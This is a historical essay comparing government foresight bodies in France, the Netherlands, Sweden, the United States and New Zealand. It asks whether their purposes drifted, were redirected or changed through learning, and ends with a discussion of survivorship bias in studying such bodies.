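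In an article named after the report, *Réflexions pour 1985*, Sudlow finds that the report's longest chapter is about the benefits of technology. He argues that the Group made a technological future look so inevitable and so complicated that readers could only go along with it, and he attributes much of this to Fourastié. The report does resemble Fourastié's earlier books, but Guiader gives good reason to doubt that Fourastié had so much influence. Other speakers largely overshadowed him in the sessions, and a team of younger rapporteurs under Robert Delapalme gave the final text its character. The planners also did not tell the public that the future was settled. Cazes wrote that a programme French television made with the Group's help would show viewers that the choice was still theirs.

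The Group made some large mistakes. Matheu, a Plan official writing in 1998, noted that it had not foreseen the microelectronic revolution and had underestimated the rise of Japan.

In June 1964 Massé wrote to Guillaumat with his main objection to the draft, which concerned a section called "values for the man of 1985". He thought it would have been very interesting to agree on "the common stock of values that we intend to preserve", but he feared that the search would divide the members and thought it wiser to leave the matter outside the Group's task. He added that it would be fairly easy to agree on sharing the fruits of growth, but that any discussion of what people should be free to do would raise the question of who held economic and political power.

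So the idea of preserving values came up four years before the students revolted, and the head of the Plan set it aside because it was divisive, not because it had no place in foresight. Andersson and Prat themselves say that the 1964 report shows a fear of young people who lack a sense of the future. They attribute this fear to American influence and say that the Group took up the work of Daniel Bell's commission. The first report could not have drawn on that work, since the Group held its last session in February 1964 and Bell's commission first met in full in October 1965.

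The report sold 20,000 copies in three months, and more than 100,000 eventually circulated. Its effect on policy is harder to judge. Cazes claimed early in 1965 that it had considerable influence on the outlines of the Fifth Plan, and Sudlow credits the Group with the new foresight units in three ministries. But Guiader found that Massé spent the winter of 1964–65 urging the Plan's commissions to read the report and that they mostly ignored him.

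### La France face au choc du futur

For the Sixth Plan (1971 to 1975), the planners convened a new group under Paul Delouvrier, a senior civil servant who had spoken to the first Group about the Paris region. Its report borrowed its title from Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock*. The report was published in 1972, after the plan it was supposed to inform had begun. Guiader gives that year in his text but gives 1973 in a footnote. The library record of the Commissariat général du Plan's *1985* (1972) lists 1972 as the year of legal deposit.

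In *Le Plan français et les études prospectives* (1975), Cazes recalled two reasons for writing it. The official reason was to provide a general backdrop for the commissions that prepared the plan, and the unofficial one was to stop Toffler, Herman Kahn and other futurologists from monopolizing prophecy. He admitted that nobody had looked closely at what a backdrop was for.

The two available accounts of the report differ a good deal. Andersson and Prat see a deep fear of social revolution in it. In their summary, Delouvrier's group believed that traditional values were being lost and that the social system could not integrate drifting young people. The group considered the universities dysfunctional and likely to disorient students, and it preferred practical training to abstract thought. It hoped that commissioning applied research from academics would allow "a profound transformation of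 the spirit that prevails in the universities". It also put equity before equality and wanted social benefits to depend more on individual circumstances.

In Cazes's account, the second report was more restrained, although he agreed that the "accidents" of mid-1968 and a change in the spirit of the times had made the planners less serene. The second group asked how changes abroad would constrain France and whether French society and culture could cope with them, but it did not join those who said that growth failed to make people happy or that it caused inequality and pollution. Cazes thought the first report had been unintentionally prescriptive, because the first group had presented as desirable an enlarged version of what the Fourth Plan was already promoting. The second group tried to avoid prescribing values, and argued that progress of any kind would require substantial changes in policy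 and in the collective preferences behind it.

Cazes was hardly neutral, since he coordinated and took part in the Sixth Plan's long-term studies, according to the author's note to Cazes (1972), *Futures research and economic planning*. His claim that the second group avoided prescribing values is also hard to reconcile with its preference for equity over equality, and Andersson and Prat are more convincing on that point.

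They are less convincing about the fear of revolution. When they compare the reports, they quote only a few short phrases from the second, such as "discontinuities in development", and none of these describes foresight as a way of detecting dangerous values. The economist Christian Stoffaës even had the opposite impression at the time. In a 1973 review that Guiader quotes, he called the report a neoliberal analysis and expected people to accuse the group of overlooking the risk of international or "societal" crises.

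Other work by the Plan offers better evidence of detection. After 1968 Cazes and Jacques Delors, who headed the Plan's social affairs service, promoted social indicators like those Bell wanted, to track social change as closely as the national accounts tracked the economy. By 1974 a research institute had compiled more than a thousand. Cazes later joked that the planners wanted to understand the dynamics, "or the dynamite", of society. But they also had a planning aim, because economic planning had failed to meet social needs. Andersson's claim therefore fits one part of the Plan's work after 1968 better than the report as a whole.

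### One body or two?

Andersson and Prat treat the two reports as the work of one 1985 Group. Guiader calls the second commission "group 85 bis" and describes it as a separate venture in a very different political climate. Cazes speaks of a "second generation".

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The Plan | The Plan |
| Head of the Plan at the start | Pierre Massé | A successor |
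| Chairman | Pierre Guillaumat | Paul Delouvrier |
| Setting | The only long-term group for its plan | One of many long-term groups |
| Raymond Aron, philosopher | Outside speaker | Contributor |
| Bertrand de Jouvenel | Member | Chaired another group for the same plan |

The Plan was the standing body. Its first group finished work in 1964, and the planners assembled another several years later. Some people took part in both, and Cazes provided continuity on the staff. But the second group had a new chairman and new contributors, including the philosopher Paul Ricœur and the sociologist Michel Crozier, so it could have produced a different report even if no one had changed his mind.

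The other long-term groups for the Sixth Plan show how much the choice of members mattered. The sociologist Benjamin Matalon studied several of them for the Plan in 1972. According to Cazes's summary of his findings, groups on single sectors, such as energy or transport, consisted mostly of technicians, who matched future supply to future demand and expected change without a break from the past. Groups on broader subjects, such as leisure or old age, had more varied members, who distrusted numbers and paid more attention to attitudes. Cazes adds that these broader groups were more tempted to describe an ideal society, or to predict a dark future if the country did not change course quickly. All the groups worked for the Plan after May 1968, so that upheaval alone cannot explain the difference in mood.

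The student revolt can explain part of the change between the two reports. A planner who took a harder look at the universities afterwards was learning from evidence, even if he drew the wrong lesson. The revolt does not explain the wish to tailor social benefits to individuals, or the demand that public services measure their costs and results. Left-wing critics thought the second report reflected the ideology of President Pompidou's government, though Guiader cites no government order to take that line.

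The reports show some sign of a slower shift inside the Plan. The first Group had already recommended that people pay true prices for some public services, and the second argued for this more strongly. Andersson and Prat also find the wish to reshape French attitudes in two later reports, from 1986 and 1990, by other authors. Their series omits a 1975 report, *Voies nouvelles pour la croissance* ("New paths for growth"), which Cazes counts as the third of its kind, so it is unclear whether the concern was continuous.

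The two reports on 1985 most likely differ because new authors took over after 1968, and partly because the planners learned from that year's revolt. Delouvrier's instructions and the minutes of his group could still show that the planners openly chose a new purpose. The French reports are a weaker example of drift within one body than the American commission, which had the same chairman throughout.

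## The Swedish futures secretariat and the Dutch scientific council

The Netherlands and Sweden each set up a standing body to study the long term. The Dutch created a provisional Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, from its Dutch initials) on 6 November 1972, and the Swedish Secretariat for Futures Studies began work in the prime minister's office on 1 February 1973. The Dutch tried to predict their country's future, gave up, and turned the council into a general policy adviser. The Swedish secretariat refused to make predictions and instead described futures that the public might choose between. It lost its place in government after about seven years.

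In *Governing the future*, Andersson and Keizer (2014) compared the two bodies and traced the difference between them to national disputes over who should study the future. Andersson is the historian of the American commission, and Keizer was a research fellow at the Dutch council.

### Two disputed plans

The Dutch plan began with Evert Willem Hofstee, a sociologist who chaired the social research council of the Royal Academy. He also sat on the OECD's science policy committee, where he picked up the idea that modern states needed experts on the long term. In 1968 the government appointed a committee under the econometrician Pieter de Wolff, which worked mostly behind closed doors. Two years later it proposed a planning council that would stand above the existing agencies, summarise how the whole society might develop and suggest alternative policies. One member, Theo Quené, thought this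 too grand and technocratic, but he held back out of respect for Hofstee. Quené later became the Council's second chairman.

The loudest protest came from the Working Group 2000, whose members belonged to the churches and the New Left. They called the plan a pact between policymakers and scientific experts over the future. The government also decided that the plan went too far. In 1971 a second committee proposed a scientific council instead. Hirsch Ballin (2023) points out in *Time and space for public policy* that this proposal did not mention alternative policies. Hirsch Ballin, a law professor, wrote his doctoral thesis about the Council in the 1970s and joined it in 2014.

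In Sweden, the Academy of Engineering Sciences proposed a government institute for technological forecasting in 1967. Critics on the left, including the systems analyst Lars Ingelstam, objected. In 1969 the Academy suggested an independent institute funded by the state and business. The Social Democratic government responded by appointing a working group under Alva Myrdal. Ingelstam joined it, along with a historian, a psychologist, a geographer and an economist.

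Myrdal's group wanted no "future dictators" and opposed expert prediction on democratic grounds. It argued that industry and scientists were making more and more decisions that voters did not control, that nobody studied the combined effects of these decisions, and that many questions had become too complicated for citizens to help decide. It thought a council of forecasters would make this worse, since people tend to accept predictions as facts. The group therefore wanted futures studies to describe several possible futures, represent the interests of future generations and others without influence, and separate what politics could change from what it could not.

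The group looked abroad for models and rejected most of them. It found the French 1985 Group too technocratic and elitist, and dismissed American futurology as a way for a superpower to decide what smaller countries could imagine. Its report, *To Choose a Future* (1972), went out to trade unions, research institutions and civic groups for comment, and part of it circulated as a cartoon.

But in *Framtidens fragmentering*, a history of the Secretariat, Haikola (2023) finds in the group's report a strong belief that Sweden could shape its own future through state planning and large reforms. Olof Palme, the prime minister, hoped that Swedish futures studies would also help poor countries resist multinational companies.

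### The founding rules

The Dutch council had been working for more than three years when parliament passed its founding act in June 1976. Most of the rules that came out of the debate addressed a specific concern.

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The Council supplies "information", not "advice" | To keep experts from taking political decisions |
| The information is for government policy, not for the government | To let parliament use it too |
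| Members serve for five years, longer than the four-year electoral cycle | To protect their independence |
| The Council sets its own programme after consulting ministers and others | To protect its independence |
| The government must respond to a report within three months | To hold ministers to account in public |

The Working Group 2000 had wanted a council that served parliament. Parliament got only the right to call meetings with the council's members, which it has seldom used. The research bureau of a small Reformed party argued that insight into the future was a matter for religion and philosophy as well as science, but the act gave neither the churches nor the public a seat.

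The Swedish rules were much looser. The Secretariat's main instruction was to promote public debate about the future, grounded in social science, and its founding act did not specify its procedures or activities. That left it free to experiment but with little protection if the government changed.

### The Dutch general survey of the future

The Council started work on a general survey of the future in 1973. The year before, the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and businessmen, had published *The Limits to Growth*, a computer study of the world economy. The Council planned sixteen sub-studies in different fields and meant to combine the probable developments into one picture of Dutch society.

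The Dutch council could not combine its forecasts for different fields, because nobody had a theory that connected them all. A forecast of traffic depends on incomes, incomes depend on employment, and employment depends on how many women take paid work, which may in turn depend on traffic. The Council first reduced its aim from an "integral" study to a "general" one. Then it chose a "surprise-free" method, which extends present trends and assumes that nothing will break them. Its chairman wrote to the prime minister that "we are not capable of doing it differently", and wondered whether such a "timid" study had any point.

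The Council published *The Next Twenty-Five Years* in 1977, with two growth paths. In variant A, the economy grew by 3% a year until 2000, which would nearly double its size from 1977. In variant B, growth fell gradually to zero by 2000. If it fell evenly from 3%, the economy would grow by roughly 40% over the same period.

Andersson and Keizer report that people inside and outside the Council judged the survey a failure. It gave no convincing picture of the future, recommended no long-term policies and ignored the public debate about futures studies. Prime Minister Joop den Uyl complained that it left out any social reaction or political change before 2000.

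Den Uyl's complaint was a little unfair. *Government and Future Research* (1989), the English version of a 1988 WRR report, explains that variant B assumed growing concern for the environment and new attitudes to work and family life. But the two variants differed only in what the experts found plausible, not in what anyone wanted, so they gave a government nothing to choose between.

Den Uyl did not send the Council a formal response. According to Hirsch Ballin, the new act required him to report the cabinet's findings, but he saw no need to. This happened within about a year of the duty to reply becoming law.

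The numbers soon looked odd as well. In both variants, unemployment would fall by 2000 to the low level left by people moving between jobs, but by 1988 the Netherlands had 665,000 unemployed, and most new studies expected the figure to stay high. Growth did drop to zero for a while, as in variant B, but because of a recession rather than greater concern for nature.

The Council concluded from this that every forecast assumes something will continue. The simplest forecast assumes that the present situation will continue, a better one assumes that a trend will, and a still better one assumes that the relation between two things will. For example, a ministry that plans schools can assume a constant number of pupils, a steady fall, or a constant relation between the number of young women and the number of births. None of these methods handles sudden breaks well, and over twenty-five years such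 breaks matter most. The Council also concluded that readers learn more from such a survey about the time when it was written than about the future.

### From prediction to policy advice

The Council's next attempt emphasized the politics. In 1980 it published a deliberately provocative picture of a country that prioritized economic growth and free markets. According to the proceedings published by the WRR, about five hundred people took part in a symposium on the study in The Hague in January 1981. Andersson and Keizer's claim that this study and its sequel received little attention therefore can't be quite right for the first one.

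Most of the reactions were hostile, as the Council had expected. The Council was more interested in the contrast with variant A, which had described nearly the same future three years earlier and caused little debate. People had treated that future as a fact and argued about it only once the Council presented it as a goal. This supports the concern of Myrdal's group that forecasts discourage debate. A few years later the resistance had almost disappeared, because most people in Dutch politics had come to accept the goal.

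The sequel, in 1983, covered sixteen policy fields. It examined each from a Christian, a liberal and a socialist point of view, with an expert-led and a society-led version of each view, making 96 combinations. The Council explicitly asked for a response this time but never received one. Hirsch Ballin's explanation is that the coalition cabinet depended on a negotiated compromise between such views, and any opinion about the pure versions would have exposed its divisions.

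In its third term, the Council considered another general survey but decided against it, for reasons given in the 1988 report. Building a survey up from separate fields would produce too many connections and alternatives to handle. A single author could organise everything around one major force, such as the limits to growth, but a council whose members disagreed could not. Government policy changed too often to serve as a starting point, and describing the Council's own ideal future would mean taking a political side. The Council proposed to study broad themes instead, such as technology and international relations.

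The Dutch Council is one of the clearest cases of learning among the older foresight bodies. It had tried twice, worked out why each attempt disappointed, and openly chose another course. It had also surveyed other Dutch agencies' futures studies. Nearly all of these studies used the middle of three official population forecasts, usually without saying why. The ministries' own studies tended to justify existing policy, while agencies further from ministers did more to identify new developments.

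The Council's later history looks more like drift. The Council had meant its thematic studies to be a modern version of the old surveys, but its interest in the long term faded. According to Hirsch Ballin, there was talk behind closed doors in the 1990s of dissolving it, and prime ministers appointed former civil servants to chair it. Its reports on social division and social security in 1996 and 1997 suited a political climate that favoured markets. Yet the mandate had not changed. The foreword to the Council's working document *overheid, wetenschap en toekomstverkenningen* (Kronjee and Jones, 2002) still lists futures research among the tasks in the founding act.

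The Council thus kept its rules but used them for a different purpose, which Mahoney and Thelen would call conversion. The prime ministers may have quietly redirected it by choosing new chairmen, since they probably wanted advice on current problems, but no order to drop long-term work has come to light.

### Solar Sweden and Uranium Sweden

The Swedish secretariat began with four projects, on working life, the international political environment, natural resources and energy. The energy project had by far the greatest effect because it coincided with a fierce national argument about nuclear power.

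Måns Lönnroth, Thomas Johansson and Peter Steen wrote its final report, *Solar vs Nuclear* (1978), which described one Sweden that ran on solar energy and another that ran on nuclear power. For each, they worked out what the country would come to depend on, which later choices the technology would rule out, and how society would change. Andersson and Keizer argue that this reversed Herman Kahn's scenario method by asking readers which future they wanted rather than which was more likely. The book sold 25,000 copies and appeared in English.

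It also prepared the ground for the 1980 referendum on nuclear power. The result favoured a gradual phase-out but did not bind the government. Andersson and Keizer date the vote to 1981 in their text but to 1980 in a note, and Haikola also gives 1980.

The study was less neutral than Andersson and Keizer suggest. Haikola shows that it concentrated on Solar Sweden, and he compares its case for renewable energy with the one that supporters of nuclear power make today. Both arguments are that rules and subsidies have favoured the rival energy source for so long that equal treatment would require special help. In the study, the state would build Solar Sweden from above through a large reform programme. Power stations would become smaller and more local, but central government would have to grow stronger to bring this about. Opponents of nuclear power took up the idea and turned it into a more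 radical vision of a society with much less central control.

Andersson and Keizer conclude that the Swedes succeeded where the Dutch failed because they involved the public. This explanation has some merit, since the Swedish public did read about two futures, argue about them and vote. But three experts had written both futures, and the Dutch also drew five hundred people to a symposium and still got no answer from their government. The Swedes also had an advantage that had little to do with participation, because they had published a book about a single decision shortly before the country had to make it.

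### Out of the prime minister's office

The Liberal Party, then in opposition, objected almost from the start to the Secretariat as an agency the Social Democrats had set up inside their own government to spread socialist futures. It put forward several motions in parliament for independent research. Palme proposed to move the Secretariat away from planning and make it more like a think tank. That would have given it more freedom to explore alternatives but made its connection to policy unclear.

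In 1974 the government reorganised research funding and took away part of the Secretariat's coordinating role. In 1975, after further complaints that parliament had no control, a parliamentary representative joined the Secretariat, which loosened its tie to the government. It later moved from the prime minister's office to the Ministry of Education. In 1979 a newly elected centre-right government decided to place it under a research coordination agency, and it moved there in 1980. Its funding also shrank.

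The Secretariat seems to have become an independent research institute later than 1985, the year Andersson and Keizer give. The Social Democrats returned to power in 1982 and appointed an inquiry, which did not recommend an independent institute until 1986. Haikola places the change in the late 1980s.

Governments and parliament made these moves openly, so they were not drift. They were redirection in a limited sense, since they changed whom the Secretariat served more than what it studied. Its opponents were not solely to blame, because Palme did not bring it back when he regained office. Instead, he set up a small futures group in the prime minister's office and recruited Lönnroth to it. A newspaper remarked in 1984 that Palme perhaps wanted some of the old secretariat back, on a smaller scale.

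### How the Swedish studies changed

Haikola's main finding is that the Secretariat's authors gradually lost faith in Sweden's power to shape its future. He calls this the fragmentation of the future, because they saw less and less of the world as something politics could change.

| Study | Date | What the authors thought Sweden could change |
|---|---|---|
| *How Much Is Enough?* | 1975 | Its own consumption and, by example, that of other countries |
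| *Solar vs Nuclear* | 1978 | Its energy system and the society around it |
| *Sweden in a New Economic World Order* | Mid-1970s to early 1980s | How well it adjusted to the world economy |
| *Care in Society* | 1982 | Parts of its public services |

In *How Much Is Enough?*, Ingelstam, who led the Secretariat until 1980, and Göran Bäckstrand proposed laws and taxes to cut resource use in several key areas. They hoped that a "different" Sweden would be an example to other rich countries. By contrast, *Care in Society* accepted the pressures of the world economy as given. It proposed moving some public care into a new "common" sector based on unpaid work. Because the work would be compulsory, the proposal set off a debate in the press about whether Sweden was becoming totalitarian.

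The move to the research agency did not cause this change, which appeared in two publications that came out before the government decided to move the Secretariat. A 1977 report on raw materials abandoned the idea of common global solutions, and a 1978 study of Sweden's international position took a gloomier view of the outside world.

Much of the change was probably learning. Researchers on the world economic order project began by asking how Sweden could help make the world more just. During the project, growth slowed, competition became harsher and the poor countries' campaign for a new order lost momentum. The researchers then asked how Sweden should adapt. They knew they had changed course, and some of their final reports treated the project's beginnings almost as history.

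The Secretariat's growing criticism of the welfare state is a better candidate for drift. In the mid-1970s, writers at the Secretariat complained that large technical systems were too complex, undemocratic and dangerous. In *The Vulnerable Society* (1980), several contributors said the same about the institutions of care and education. Haikola describes a steady extension of an old argument to new targets, and there is no sign that anyone at the Secretariat decided on it. However, each project had its own team, so some of the change may reflect new authors rather than a change of mind.

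### Did either body make the American turn?

Daniel Bell, the chairman of the American commission, lost most of his confidence but was still afraid. The Swedish authors also lost confidence at about the same time, but most of them concluded that Sweden had to adjust, and adjustment is still a planning aim. Their studies therefore moved from one kind of planning to another more than from planning to guarding against dangers.

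The Dutch and Swedish bodies had protective aims from the start. Andersson and Keizer write that both began mainly as a way to safeguard the welfare state in a more uncertain world. Myrdal's group also wanted to protect democracy from experts and Swedish neutrality from the superpowers.

The Swedish inquiry of 1986 came close to predicting an American turn. According to Haikola, it observed that futures studies had grown up with the utopia of the welfare state, which people no longer believed in. It warned that the studies might now become purely defensive or conserving, against their original purpose. That warning does not describe the latest studies well, because a proposal to replace part of public care with compulsory unpaid work is not an attempt to conserve the welfare state.

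In 1988 the Dutch council, the WRR, gave planning and guarding against threats roughly equal weight. In its official summary of that year's report, it recommended futures research as a way to see both opportunities and "threats that have to be avoided". Hirsch Ballin dates the council's greater interest in risk to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, especially from 2004. He calls its new attention to tensions and precautions "intuitive", which suggests that the members never formally adopted it as an aim. But the attacks had given them a reason to change, so the shift was at least partly learning.

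The size of the change is hard to judge because Hirsch Ballin mixes history with advice. He wants the Council to concentrate on reducing serious risks to society, and he cites its reports on security (2017) and migration (2020) as examples. Almost any author writing on those subjects would aim to guard against risks. He describes other recent reports, including ones on work, debt and AI, mainly as attempts to broaden readers' minds. The Council may therefore have become more cautious or only chosen more worrying subjects.

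Hirsch Ballin also says that policies to stabilise society should not simply preserve it as it is, and he offers dykes and insurance as models. He comes closer to Bell when he asks the Council, in its next fifty years, to help defend democracy and the rule of law against movements that reject them, but he does not claim that this was already its purpose.

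## Two bodies that were closed: the US Office of Technology Assessment and New Zealand's Commission for the Future

The Dutch council survived talk of dissolving it, and the Swedish secretariat moved several times before it left government. Two other advisory bodies of the 1970s were closed. The New Zealand government abolished its Commission for the Future in 1982, and the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. There is no clear sign that OTA's aims had changed by then. The New Zealand commission did start a series on disasters in its last year or so, but people in Wellington already expected the commission to close.

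### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created OTA through *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which became law on 13 October that year. Lawmakers often had to decide whether to support or regulate a new technology without an independent source of information about its likely effects. OTA's basic function was to give them "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts". *The Genie in the Bottle*, an early comment on the act in Resources, argued that assessment could promote technologies as well as restrain them, because a useful invention may languish if its maker cannot profit from it for long. OTA's task therefore left room for both planning and guarding aims.

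The act also required the staff to identify a technology's effects, trace causes where possible, look for other technologies and programmes that would serve the same goal, and compare the results. A committee considering a subsidy for coal-fired power stations, for example, could learn what else might supply the electricity and how each choice would affect air quality.

A board of twelve members of Congress governed OTA, with six from each house and six from each party. The director sat on the board but had no vote. A recommendation needed a majority of seven votes, so neither party could issue one alone.

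The act did not forbid the staff to make recommendations, but it required them in three places to identify or compare alternatives and did not require them to choose one. The staff decided to list options. *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*, in Physics Today, reports that each full assessment gave Congress several policies to choose from, and that OTA produced nearly 750 publications in 23 years with a staff of 200.

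The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that this neutrality was a strategy for survival. OTA worked for committees with members from both parties and could not risk alienating either. The board's make-up fits his argument. But the act had directed the staff towards alternatives from the start, so they did not have to develop the habit under pressure.

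OTA's neutrality about policy did not prevent controversy, because factual findings can also damage a policy. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter concluded in a paper for OTA that a near-perfect space-based defence against missiles was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The paper infuriated supporters of President Reagan's missile defence programme.

### The case for closing OTA and the case against

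The Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending. OTA cost a little over $20 million a year, so closing it would save little, but it would let them show that they had eliminated a whole agency. Critics also said that its studies often took longer than the debates they were meant to inform, and that other agencies or the National Academies could do the same work. Some conservatives thought it leaned towards the Democrats. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman on OTA's board, led the attempt to save it. Defenders replied that one bad decision about a weapon or a power plant could cost far more than OTA did, and that nobody else did this work for Congress.

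Later events count against the claim that the OTA duplicated other agencies' work. In 2002 Congress began to build up technology assessment at its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which would have been unnecessary if other agencies had already filled the gap. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counted 16 GAO technology assessments by 2019. That year the GAO opened a new office for this work and planned to expand the office's staff from 49 analysts to 140. The complaint that the OTA was slow is harder to dismiss, since a study is of little use to legislators if it arrives after they have voted.

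Whether to revive OTA is still debated. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* argues for bringing it back, while the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports lingering doubts, mainly among conservatives, about whether its model worked and about its "political baggage". Little would need rebuilding in law, because Congress cut off OTA's funding but left its founding act in place. The US Code's *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* (2013) still included OTA's original purpose eighteen years after the office closed.

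It is unclear whether OTA's aims changed before 1995. Its statutory task did not, and its lists of options reveal few aims of its own that could be classed as planning or guarding. Its subjects may have become gloomier, but committee chairs could request studies, so the shift could reflect what Congress ordered, which would be redirection rather than drift. Comparing its early and late assessments, along with the letters that requested them, could settle the question.

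OTA was cautious about taking sides, which is different from aiming to guard against a technology's dangers. An analyst can be equally neutral when listing ways to build nuclear power stations and ways to ban them. This caution probably helped OTA through the 1980s, when Republicans held the White House and, for six years, the Senate. It did not prevent OTA's closure in 1995, and may even have contributed to it, because no party feels obliged to defend an office that has never taken its side.

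### New Zealand's two planning bodies

In 1976 a task force on economic and social planning proposed two new bodies for New Zealand, one for the distant future and one for the next few years. The government named the first members of the Commission for the Future that August, and the New Zealand Planning Act 1977 gave both a legal basis. The McGuinness Institute's *Revisiting Tomorrow* (2019) reprints the relevant clauses.

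| | Commission for the Future | New Zealand Planning Council |
|---|---|---|
| Looked ahead | About thirty years | Five to ten years |
| Legal task | Study long-term possibilities, inform all members of Parliament and the public, promote discussion | Advise the government, help coordinate planning, recommend priorities |
| Politicians with a seat | A minister and an opposition member | A minister |
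| Maximum size | 11 | 14 |
| Closed | 1982 | 1991 |

The Commission also had to pay special attention to science and technology. James Duncan, a professor of chemistry, chaired it, and Roger Douglas of the opposition Labour Party sat on it throughout. It reported to a minister on what might happen but, unlike the Council, had no duty to say what the government should do about it.

The Commission's staff took seriously its duty to promote discussion. They published booklets on New Zealanders' goals, and ran a national opinion survey in 1980 and a "televote" in 1981. In a televote, organisers recruit people by telephone, post them information and arguments, and record their answers after they have had time to think. Dick Ryan, the former naval officer who directed the staff, thought the Commission's public debates were the nearest any country had come to "anticipatory democracy".

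The Commission also produced scenarios for 2010, some of them economic models and others closer to fiction. A 1981 report on communications imagined a farmer outside Dunedin who breeds genetically engineered blue sheep so that school jerseys need no dye, but whose local school board has just chosen tartan. A terminal in his home office fetches prices from London and Bahrain overnight and prints a list of options, and he makes the day's decisions in ten minutes.

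### Nuclear war and the disaster reports

The Commission for the Future was concerned about nuclear war well before its last year. *Some visions of the future world* (1979) argued that New Zealand had to decide whether the risk of such a war was a reason to stop being aligned with one of the likely combatants. The question was awkward for a government committed to a defence treaty with the United States.

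In May 1980 the Commission's Dick Ryan told the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, that he saw "a romantic and exciting future" of small communities, garage factories and houses powered by the sun and wind. According to the profile, *Dick Ryan's job is to look into the future*, he expected this to take about thirty years and the Third World War to be fought in that time.

The disaster series began in September 1981 with a report on natural disasters by George Preddey, a physicist on the staff. He wrote that there was no definitive evidence yet that carbon dioxide was changing the climate, possibly because the atmosphere responds after a long delay. Climate modellers largely agreed that warming would come, and Preddey thought farm and energy policy should take some account of that.

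Preddey then led the group behind *Future Contingencies 4. Nuclear Disaster* (Preddey, Kjellström and colleagues, 1982). The group drew on a 1979 OTA study for the effects of the bombs. A one-megaton bomb that exploded 2,400 metres up would destroy typical houses as far as seven kilometres away. The group thought an attack on New Zealand unlikely and did not expect much harm from fallout after a war in the northern hemisphere. It expected the worst damage to come from the loss of New Zealand's trading partners.

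Some people objected that planning for a nuclear war makes one more likely. The New Zealand Foundation for Peace Studies had written to every member of Parliament in 1980 to criticise an earlier essay on such planning. Preddey and colleagues accepted that the argument must seem persuasive in countries that were targets, but they thought New Zealand was remote enough to work for peace and prepare to survive a war at the same time. Their report therefore aims both to guard against nuclear war and to plan for surviving it.

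Their preface comes close to announcing a new purpose. It describes warning of possible disasters as one of the most important functions of futures studies, and says it is easier to be cautious about the coming decades than to welcome them. Taken alone, it would be good evidence of a shift from planning to guarding against disaster.

That turn looks much smaller beside the rest of the Commission's output. The McGuinness Institute's catalogue lists 21 Commission publications dated 1981 or 1982. Judging by their titles, three were about disasters and twelve about communications, though most of the twelve were working papers for a single study. The preface also states that the views in the series belong to its authors and not necessarily to the Commission.

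Drift is a poor description even of the disaster series, which came partly from learning and partly from a choice of subject. When two new directors took over in June 1981, the Commission was openly planning its programme for the next two years, and one of its working groups was on disasters. The series also drew on new material, citing American government reports on the global environment from 1980 and 1981.

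### Why the Commission was abolished

By April 1981, many people were already speculating that the Commission would be closed. In a Press article, *Shortcomings in planning N.Z.'s future* (1981), Riddell called it the most obvious candidate for scrapping among the planning agencies. People found its work vague, academic and full of jargon, and ministers wanted "concrete options". Ryan had also resigned to stand for Parliament for Social Credit, a rival party. Riddell thought the government might forgive him for that, but not for his criticism of where New Zealand was heading.

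The first disaster report came out five months after Riddell's article, so the series cannot have started the talk of closure. The series and the earlier writing on nuclear war may each have made ministers more determined to close the Commission, but there is no direct evidence that either did. Menzies (2018), in *A Partial History of Futures Thinking in New Zealand*, says only that the Commission "attracted the ire" of the prime minister, Robert Muldoon. Menzies once chaired the trust that Duncan founded to carry on the Commission's work, so he is not neutral, but Riddell's account supports his.

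The Commission closed in stages. The nuclear report of March 1982 warned that abolition might prevent two further reports in the series. In April the Press article *Commission will continue to function* (1982) reported that Preddey had been given notice and that the Commission would in effect cease to exist on 12 May. The Commission could not legally end until Parliament changed the law, and the *New Zealand Planning Act 1982* did so from 1 October.

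The government kept the Planning Council and gave it some of the Commission's functions, but decided to cut it from 14 members to eight and reduce its budget. According to *Planning Council to be reduced*, a Press report of 21 April 1982, the minister, Bill Birch, said the Council would still choose its own work and publish what it liked. He also noted that the Council itself had once suggested that advisory bodies lapse after about five years unless someone confirmed their value.

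Muldoon also criticised the Council, calling some of its recommendations "unhelpful" that same year, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Our history*. But the Council worked on taxes, jobs and exports, and the head of the Treasury sat on it, so it was probably more useful to ministers than a commission studying the year 2010.

Caution might not have saved the Commission. Its critics already found it too vague, and OTA lost its funding even though it supplied the sort of options that New Zealand's ministers said they were missing. The disclaimer in the disaster series put some distance between the Commission and the series' authors, but if it was meant as protection, it came too late.

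### What the survivors hide

Most bodies with long records are ones that governments chose to keep. A study of how common drift is would naturally start with these bodies, so it risks survivorship bias, the error of treating survivors as typical of the whole group.

The error can go either way. Suppose governments found 100 advisory bodies, and half of them drift. The numbers below are invented.

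| | Drifted | Did not drift | Share that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bodies founded | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Survivors, if drifting helps a body last | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Survivors, if governments close bodies that drift | 10 | 40 | 20% |

A study of surviving bodies measures drift accurately only if drifting and steady bodies are equally likely to last. If bodies last by quietly adapting to whatever the government of the day wants to hear, drift will look almost universal among the survivors. If ministers instead notice when a body has strayed from its task and close it, the survivors will look steadier than the whole group was.

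A separate problem is that older bodies have had more time to drift. Suppose every body has a 2% chance each year of starting to drift, and drifting doesn't affect its survival. After six years, about the lifetime of New Zealand's Commission, 11% of bodies will have started to drift (1 − 0.98⁶). After fifty years, 64% will have. A historian who compared old survivors with bodies that closed young would find far more drift among the survivors, and might wrongly conclude that drifting had helped them survive.

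Studies of foresight often choose bodies that have survived. The School of International Futures chose Canada as a case partly because its foresight structures were among the most resilient, and gave New Zealand's Commission a single entry in a timeline. That is sensible in a study of what makes foresight effective, but cases chosen this way cannot show how often such bodies drift. Closure is not rare, either. The New Zealand Productivity Commission, another independent body, no longer exists, and one of its former members wrote *How Can We Make Independent Public Policy Institutions a Less Fragile Species?* (Rosenberg, 2025).

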